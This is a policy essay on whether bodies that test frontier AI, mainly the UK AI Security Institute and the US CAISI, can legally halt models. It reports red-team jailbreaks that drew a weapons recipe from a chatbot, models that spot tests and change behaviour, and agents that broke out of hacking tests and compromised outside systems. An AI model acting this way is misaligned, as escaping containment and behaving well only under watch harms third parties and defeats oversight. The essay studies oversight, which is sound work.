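# Can the bodies that test frontier AI models legally stop them?

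## What evaluators do, and what a power to stop would be

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. At the end of 2026, these are the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others. Before such a model is released, and often afterwards, outside bodies usually called evaluators test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries hard to get around them. Some evaluators are part of a government and others are private.

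Most evaluators can only advise. They tell the developer, and sometimes a government, what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. Some authorities can legally stop a model, meaning they can halt or forbid its training, internal use, release or continued supply. These authorities are usually not the bodies that ran the tests.

Britain opened the first government AI safety institute in November 2023. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release at the time, described its job as testing models before and after their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since set up something similar.

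### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is an organised attempt to get a model to do something, and a record of how far the attempt got. A reporter watched one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, for an article carried by The Indian Express. Four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

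That was a test of safeguards, but other tests measure capability. The institute's staff found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. The institute also studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, because a model that can spot a test may behave well only during it.

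An evaluation produces a finding, such as how long it takes to get hacking tips out of a chatbot. AISI's testers took about six hours with a new version of ChatGPT. Further testing can't settle whether that is reassuring or alarming, because somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Nobody in Britain has done so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

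A test result is at first only advisory, because the law obliges no one to act on it. A binding order is an instruction backed by law, with a penalty for disobedience. An evaluator that can only advise has no legal means of stopping a company that decides to go ahead. For example, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the edited text of a podcast, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, the testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This account is second-hand, so the details deserve some caution.

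Advice can still achieve something. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, says that companies try to repair the faults his team finds and report back. A developer that wants to know about its own weaknesses benefits a lot from an adviser. Whether the tester can legally stop the developer matters only when the two disagree.

There are three main kinds of evaluator. The first is government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists AISI under "Advisory bodies, offices or processes". The second is a regulator's own technical staff, such as those at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose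 AI models. The third is private groups, such as Apollo Research and the non-profit METR, which depend on developers for access. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Four stages at which someone might stop a model

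"Stopping a model" means different things at different stages. During training, the developer feeds the model data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. During internal deployment, the developer's staff try out the unreleased model or have it work on software, including the software for its successor. At release, outsiders get the model for the first time, whether they are the public or a few chosen customers. After release, the developer keeps the model running and people keep using it, often for a long time.

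A legal power over one of these stages does not necessarily cover the others, because laws apply to particular acts. A rule about selling a product, for example, does not bind a company that is not yet selling it. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that the UK laws which could apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators can neither test a system before its release nor prevent the release. This is partly the government's choice. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer of February 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government wanted the vast majority of AI systems regulated "at the point of use".

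Events in July 2026 exposed the weakness of relying on control at release alone. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. In both cases the damage came from testing and involved no customers, so a power to forbid release would not have prevented it.

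Internal deployment also matters because an authority that blocks only a model's release leaves the developer free to keep using it for research. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes a November 2026 letter in which AISI told the Prime Minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this is accelerating. Conversely, 80,000 Hours points out that a halt to building more powerful models would not affect today's chatbots.

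After a model's release, whether anyone can stop it depends almost entirely on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, customers can only send questions and receive answers, and the developer can switch the service off the same day. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run, alter or share the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A court can order the developer to take down its download page, but it can't recover copies already on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, held by people nobody can identify. The law can still punish a person who misuses a copy, but a decision to stop the model itself is useful only before the weights are published.

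Geography also limits what a British regulator could stop. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish theirs as open weights. Even with every power the committee wants, a British regulator could not easily halt a training run in Texas, although it could keep a foreign company's service out of Britain.

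### Four powers, and how they come apart

Giving evaluators "teeth" can mean any of four legal powers, which much of the discussion fails to distinguish: to see a model, to impose conditions on it, to stop it, and to punish its developer. California offered examples of all four within one week of November 2026, when a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published its recommendations. These are proposals, not yet law.

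A power to see lets an authority demand the model itself or information about it. The panel would make developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development. A power to impose conditions lets the authority permit something only if the developer meets a requirement. Under the panel's proposal, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. The power to stop, which made the headlines, is an emergency shutdown order for cases in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. As for punishment, Jefferson Public Radio reports that in the same week the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Like a fine, a liability lawsuit comes after the harm and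 is meant to deter further harm through its cost.

Any of these can exist without the rest. In the spring of 2026, the White House was considering a federal review of new models that would have let officials examine a model without necessarily being able to block it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That seems right where a company is determined to go ahead, but access is still useful because an authority without it will rarely know when to use its other powers. An official may also be able to stop a model without having tested it, based on someone else's report.

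The lines between these powers are not always clear. A condition that no developer can meet is in effect a ban. Prior approval, which bars a model's release until an authority agrees, is stronger than a power to stop, because a slow or understaffed regulator then delays the release instead of letting it go ahead. Most rich countries require prior approval for medicines, and Baroness Chakrabarti made this comparison when the human rights committee questioned regulators in February 2026.

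A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets out its functions. Campaigners often ask for this on behalf of testing institutes, and it does stop a minister from quietly closing them. But the act may give a body no authority over companies, or authority over the wrong thing. The regulators at that hearing, which oversee communications (Ofcom), data protection and equality in Britain, all rest on statute and have enforcement powers. But none of them can refuse a new AI product or insist on approving it first, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Their powers begin only when someone uses the product.

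### Where authority comes from, and what happens when a company refuses

A statute is the firmest legal basis for stopping a model. If an act of Parliament or Congress says that an official may halt a model, a company that carries on may face a fine, a court order or in some cases prosecution, depending on the act. The official's power extends only as far as the act's text allows, but an act written for one purpose can sometimes be used for another. The United States had no law on stopping AI models in June 2026, but it did have export controls. After an order under those controls, two Anthropic models "went dark worldwide" for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

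An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal departments. It binds a private company only as far as a statute or constitutional power supports it, and a later president can revoke it. Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, led to a federal framework for new models that the administration had still not published by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders therefore did not know, beginning with which models the framework covers.

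A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and only to its terms. If a developer promises an evaluator three weeks with a model but gives it only one week, the evaluator can sue and may win damages. In principle, a developer could also agree not to release a model without the evaluator's consent. But it has little reason to agree to this, and it can always choose an evaluator that asks for less.

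Most testing in Britain and America has rested on voluntary promises, and their record is mixed. Companies sometimes choose to hold models back. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both firms pointed in November to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. But at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, developers agreed to give the new British institute their models before release, and by the following year some had not done so. The only penalty available was embarrassment. A committee of MPs proposed that the next government identify the companies that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Promises can also fail even when the company wants to keep them. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies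 had finished their own reviews, and the institute waited 17 days to regain access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report.

Governments can also get what they want by asking, as that last episode suggests, and none of these four sources of authority quite covers this. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, and that OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at their request. A White House official said that the government does not approve private AI releases. Both can be true, because a company may well agree to a request from a government that has just shown what its export controls can do. The question of who can *legally* stop a model is therefore narrower than the question of who can stop it in practice. The difference matters most to the company that receives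 the request, since a court has little to review when the government has only asked.

### The questions to put to every case

Arrangements that look similar often differ on one of the following points, and a gap in any of them can mean that a power to stop has little practical use.

1. Who tests the model? It may be a public institute, a regulator's own staff, a private group or the developer itself, and what matters is whether the tester can insist on access or has to ask for it.
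2. Who decides? The House of Commons committee would split the work three ways, with ministers setting the limits, AISI supplying the technical evidence and a new regulator enforcing the result, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises it.
3. At which stage does the power apply: training, internal deployment, release, or afterwards?
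4. What triggers it? A test score, an incident, the amount of computing power used in training and an official's bare judgement are all possible. Vague triggers are hard to enforce and precise ones go out of date. A bill now before the UK Parliament would ban any AI system able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities and so seriously damage national security, which leaves someone with the job of establishing that a given system can.
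5. What is the penalty for disobeying? Without one, an order is a strongly worded request. A fine that a company can pay out of a week's revenue may not be much better.
6. What appeal does the developer have? Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Speed counts here as much as principle. A right of appeal that takes six months to exercise is not worth much against an order that lasts 18 days.

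## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, because it is a unit of a government department and Parliament has passed no act that creates it or gives it powers.

### A unit of government with no act of its own

A British department can hire scientists, sign agreements and publish reports without special legislation, since any private body can do the same, but it needs an act of Parliament to make a company hand over a model or to punish it for refusing. No act gives AISI these powers, so it depends entirely on companies' consent.

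Official documents support this. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, from June 2025, calls it a directorate, an ordinary internal division of a department. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, needed only a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, to rename it from the AI Safety Institute and announce a new team on criminal misuse. Ministers can't usually change a body so easily when an act of Parliament sets out its functions. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), the junior minister who replied in *AI Security Institute*, gave the government's usual answer that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

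In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science and technology department, AISI's parent department, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office now announces the institute's appointments, as it did in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also advises the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce on security. The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no more authority over companies. A later prime minister could move the institute again, or close it, with another announcement.

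In June 2026 AISI reported having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' spending at that rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit is to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) go out of control. The money will pay for more and better tests, but it doesn't authorise either body to give companies orders.

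### From the agreement to the published finding

An evaluation starts with an agreement between AISI and the developer. The companies have been partners from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how fast their technology was moving. The agreements are voluntary, and a developer that releases a model without involving AISI breaks no law. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because AISI can download them like anyone else once the developer has published the weights.

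The developer then provides access to the model, and the kind of access AISI needs depends on the test. To measure the model's capabilities, AISI wants the safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Only the developer can supply that version. To measure the safeguards, AISI needs the configuration that customers will get, which the developer may still be changing in the last days before release.

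AISI does much of its testing for hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The institute's cyber team built one called Zero Energy for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It imitates a company network whose design has been through a security review. The team planted no way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the builders did not know about. Both Astra models found one with their cyber safeguards off.

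After the tests, AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix anything. The developer does not have to let AISI check the fix. In April 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that reliably gets past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Shakeel Hashim reports in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Hashim accepts that the model may have been safe to release, but he objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI.

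Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. So when AISI has said nothing about a model, outsiders often can't tell whether it has examined it.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, and OpenAI began supplying the model to selected customers on 3 September 2026. AISI published its most critical finding on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with the cyber safeguards off, Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source software projects in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs.

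The finding had no legal effect. OpenAI did not have to pause the rollout or respond, and no minister had to make a decision. OpenAI may well have known the result before 3 September, given when the testing took place, but its first customers had been using Astra for 25 days before they could read about it. Even a regulator with the power to stop the rollout would have needed more evidence before using it, because a simulation without safeguards doesn't establish how the released version behaves.

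AISI's findings influence the government, which usually responds by advising the potential victims. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model was a substantial advance in offensive hacking. Ministers used the result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which urged companies to change how they respond to cyber threats. This is probably the best use of a finding that isn't legally binding, since companies can improve their defences without waiting for Anthropic to act.

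The lack of an act also weakens Parliament's oversight of the institute. No law requires AISI to report to MPs, so they have to rely on ministers and invitations. In September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away. He wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

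### How AISI lost access and regained it

Britain's early access to frontier models looked secure until September 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). In August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called such access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same.

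On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use, and AISI was not one of them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit the model for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations and that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

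Anthropic did not explain its decision when the press asked. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked for it, but nobody confirmed this, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a second-hand account on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika that also draws on the *Financial Times*. Anthropic had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That is consistent with an American request, but also with Anthropic being careful after the June export order.

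On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra only weeks before, unless American testers had already finished with Astra.

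In a letter to Byrne that ITPro quoted on 25 September, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that AISI had tested Astra before its release and was "in daily conversation" with developers, including Anthropic. His explanation makes the exclusion look less like a snub to Britain, but it also means that AISI got no better access than any other foreign body, despite its long relationship with Anthropic.

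Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that this followed work with developers and the US government. According to The Indian Express, Narayan named one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December publication on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it has kept its access to OpenAI's models, at least.

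### Is the voluntary model worth keeping?

The main argument for testing by agreement is that it gives AISI early access. AISI sees some models before their release, and with safeguards off, even though Britain has no frontier developer to pressure. A legal demand might get it less access, since a foreign company could respond by launching late in Britain or handing over only what the law required. Engineers are also more likely to tell testers where a model is weak if the testers can't use the answer to fine the engineers' employer. Finally, testing by agreement is fast. AISI can start studying a new danger within a month, whereas a statutory body might first have to establish that the danger falls within its remit.

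The dispute weakened the first of these arguments most. AISI lost early access to a model that Anthropic was promoting for its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, the fields where an outside check is most useful. It then had to wait for other new models because a foreign government asked two companies to delay its access. AISI can presumably test a model as a customer once it is on sale, but customers get the version with safeguards on, and AISI's advice would come too late to affect the release.

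A legal power would not necessarily have solved the problem. If Britain had already banned the release of any frontier model that AISI had not tested, the ban would have done nothing about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not supplying it to anyone in Britain. The ban could have mattered on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between the White House's wishes and their British customers, though they might have chosen the White House. The leverage Britain gets from a legal power over its market roughly matches the market's value to the company, which is substantial for a product on general sale and almost nothing for a restricted one.

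The evidence on AISI's candour is mixed. A body that depends on goodwill has a reason to be polite about the companies it tests, and de Zoete's letter was very polite. But AISI kept publishing unwelcome results. It described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 before Anthropic withheld the next version, and it published the Astra finding while the White House's request was reportedly still in force. No one has shown that Anthropic was retaliating for the Mythos 5 report, and the exclusion of every other foreign organisation is some evidence that it wasn't. Still, a developer could lawfully retaliate, and AISI's staff must know this when they decide what to publish.

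The minister's announcement that testing of the latest generation was under way came less than three weeks after the releases of 22 September. That is quick for diplomacy and probably quicker than a court case would have been, but it is slow compared with a release, and the three models were already out.

On balance, the voluntary model seems to produce information well but offer little guarantee of it. This is tolerable for a research institute, but much less so if the government has no other way to find out what a new model can do. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments and answering louder calls for regulation.

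Ministers have become slightly more open to legislation. Narayan told Reuters in August that if regulation came to look like a way to secure testing before deployment, "of course, we will look at it". In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reported that on 24 October he rejected letting "tech barons" "let rip" on the economy. None of these statements committed the government to compulsory testing, and they fell well short of the business committee's call for a regulator with enforcement powers.

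### What other British authorities could do

In his October announcement Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal, since he had no general power to order it. He also said the government would use "every power at our disposal". Other authorities do have some relevant powers, but Parliament created all of them for other purposes.

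Data protection law comes closest to an everyday power to stop an AI service. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order an organisation to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and it can fine a large company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Developers train their models on text that includes personal data, so in principle such an order could cover training as well as a finished chatbot. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power in March 2023, under the European law from which Britain's derives. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

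But such an order requires a breach of data protection rules, and a model's most dangerous abilities need not involve one. The ICO would have no grounds to act against a model that learned to design a virus from lawfully obtained scientific papers. After the July hacking incidents, the ICO said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was "monitoring developments closely". ITPro saw little sign of a crackdown, because the ICO had just proposed giving innovators temporary relief from parts of data protection law.

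The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine deals in which someone gains control of a company or a sensitive asset, including technology and know-how, and then block them, undo them or attach conditions. In 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could perhaps also stop a British developer from selling its model weights to a foreign buyer, or make security testing a condition of a takeover. But the act does not apply when a company trains and releases its own model, however dangerous the model is, because the company is not selling control of anything.

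The reorganisation of July 2026 also left this power and the testers in different departments. According to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, the Investment Security Unit administers the act. The unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in the same changes that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office. Officials in the two departments can still send each other reports.

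Cyber security law mostly protects the targets of an attack. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to secure their systems and report serious incidents. They also cover some digital businesses, including cloud providers. A regulator could make a hospital cut off an AI system that was putting its network at risk, but could not make the developer withdraw the model. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove that someone knew the access was unauthorised. If an AI agent breaks out of a test that its developer believed was sealed, it's not obvious whom to charge.

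The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the regulations to data centres and let ministers give directions to regulated organisations when national security is at stake. A direction to a data centre in Britain could conceivably interrupt a training run there, although the bill is about the security of the centre's systems, not what its customers compute. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules to deal with autonomous systems that escape human oversight, and would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Both steps would help officials find out about a problem, but neither amounts to a power to stop a model.

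The remaining power, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is the broadest and the hardest to use. In an emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities, requisition property and create offences. The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of money, energy, communications or health services, so an AI agent's attack on banks or hospitals could qualify. Ministers could then, in theory, use regulations to order a British data centre to shut down a model or abandon a training run.

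But the emergency must be happening or about to happen, the need must be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No government used these powers in the act's first twenty years, which included the Covid-19 pandemic. A worrying test result about a model that has not yet harmed anyone would be a weak basis for their first use.

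Ministers could therefore halt a training run in Britain only if there were a data protection breach or something close to a national emergency. Location is still the stronger obstacle, because even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, can train its models on its parent company's computers in other countries.

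## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: voluntary review before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), like AISI, tests models with the companies' consent and cannot stop a model. But companies have more reason to agree to American requests than to British ones, because the US government can also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Testing by agreement inside a standards agency

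CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement. NIST maintains reference standards for industry and writes technical guidance that companies can follow or ignore. It has no regulatory power over AI developers, so it can't license a model, inspect a company against its will or impose a fine. Federal departments sometimes make a NIST standard compulsory for their own suppliers, but then the obligation comes from the department.

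The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

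Under these agreements, CAISI examines models before their release and sometimes afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, for the same reason that AISI asks for them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when a test uses classified information, as a test of weapons knowledge may. NIST lists the benefits as shared information, better government understanding and "voluntary product improvements".

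By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before a release or whether any led a developer to change its plans, so the total is weak evidence of influence. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI's budget of £66 million a year is many times larger.

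### The order of 2 June 2026, clause by clause

In early May the White House was considering something tougher than agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions reports of possible "pre-clearance of new models", a form of prior approval. On 2 June President Trump signed a milder document, Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

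Section 1 states the order's purpose and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 mostly covers defending government networks. It also directs officials to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order therefore treats these models partly as a danger and partly as tools the government wants to distribute.

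Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a scheme for new models. They were the Treasury secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The order does not name CAISI. Even the Commerce secretary was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the signed order with a draft from May.

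Section 3(a) of the order creates a classified benchmarking process to test models' hacking ability. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes that determination after consulting others. The order doesn't define the term in any other way, such as by computing power, cost or number of users, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

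The secrecy has some justification, since developers would learn from a published test what to train for, and attackers would learn what to look for. But a developer may not know where the threshold lies until it asks, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the threshold equally to every company.

Clause (b) describes a "voluntary framework" under which developers may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

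Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and software companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. The government's access would begin before 1 March, and no earlier than 30 January. A developer that offers only three days is still within the terms. If a developer skips the trusted partners and releases straight to the public, it isn't clear what the 30 days would count back from. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, BGR reports, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

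Section 3 doesn't specify what happens if the tests reveal a problem. The NSA's director can designate a model as covered, but this doesn't oblige the developer to delay, restrict or change the model.

The reason is clause (c), which bars officials from reading Section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Section 3 therefore provides no legal basis for a licence, but the clause leaves open whether another law could. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's export controls.

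Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that believed officials were running a disguised licensing scheme could not sue them for breaking clause (c). It would have to base its lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution, and would probably need a formal decision to challenge.

The remaining part, Section 4, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It gives no one a way to block the release of the models they use.

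### From the text to the practice

The industry was already familiar with the trusted-partner stage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks, and that it announced another 150 organisations on the day of the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, and they had reason to, because it asked them to do roughly what the most cautious of them were already doing.

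The 60 days ended on 1 August, but the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders have had to infer its terms from what officials asked of companies.

American officials have asked companies for more than the order describes. Their request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 loosely fits clause (b), because the framework includes choosing who gets a model early. Their September request that companies keep new models from AISI does not fit, because the order doesn't mention other governments' testers. The companies seem to have complied anyway.

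### When voluntary review becomes compulsory

Several law firms have argued that a voluntary scheme like this one can become compulsory in practice, and Conner's title calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) stresses instead that the order favours voluntary cooperation and disclaims any authority to license. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Alston & Bird is describing the order's text and the others are describing how companies respond to it.

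A company might feel compelled to submit a model for review for several reasons. The government is a large customer that can buy elsewhere, and it controls export licences. Banks and hospitals may refuse a model that federal testers haven't seen, and after an accident a court might ask why the developer skipped a review that its competitors accepted. The pressure from banks, hospitals and courts doesn't depend on anyone making a threat, and it would make review a normal part of doing business, as meeting many private product standards already is.

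In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech they dislike. To decide whether an official's request amounts to a threat, American courts use a rough test that considers the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. How far releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled, but these factors are sensible to check either way.

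CAISI's agreements are weak evidence that companies are compelled to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, under another president and long before the export order. The three newer agreements are more ambiguous, because NIST announced them a day after the reports about pre-clearance, and a company might well sign a mild agreement to head off a harsh rule. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because the company held back a product it could lawfully have sold, though it may have had its own reasons for caution.

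A developer's refusal would be the most informative test of whether the scheme is voluntary. If a developer turned down a request, released its model on schedule and then lost a federal contract or received an export order that its competitors did not, it would be hard to keep calling the scheme voluntary. If nothing happened to the developer, the claim that the scheme is compulsory in practice would look much weaker. Such a case is at least possible, since Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in NIST's May announcement. An email linking cooperation to a licence, or a federal contract requiring a review, would also be useful evidence. But companies that comply quietly leave few records, so the absence of such documents would be only weak evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

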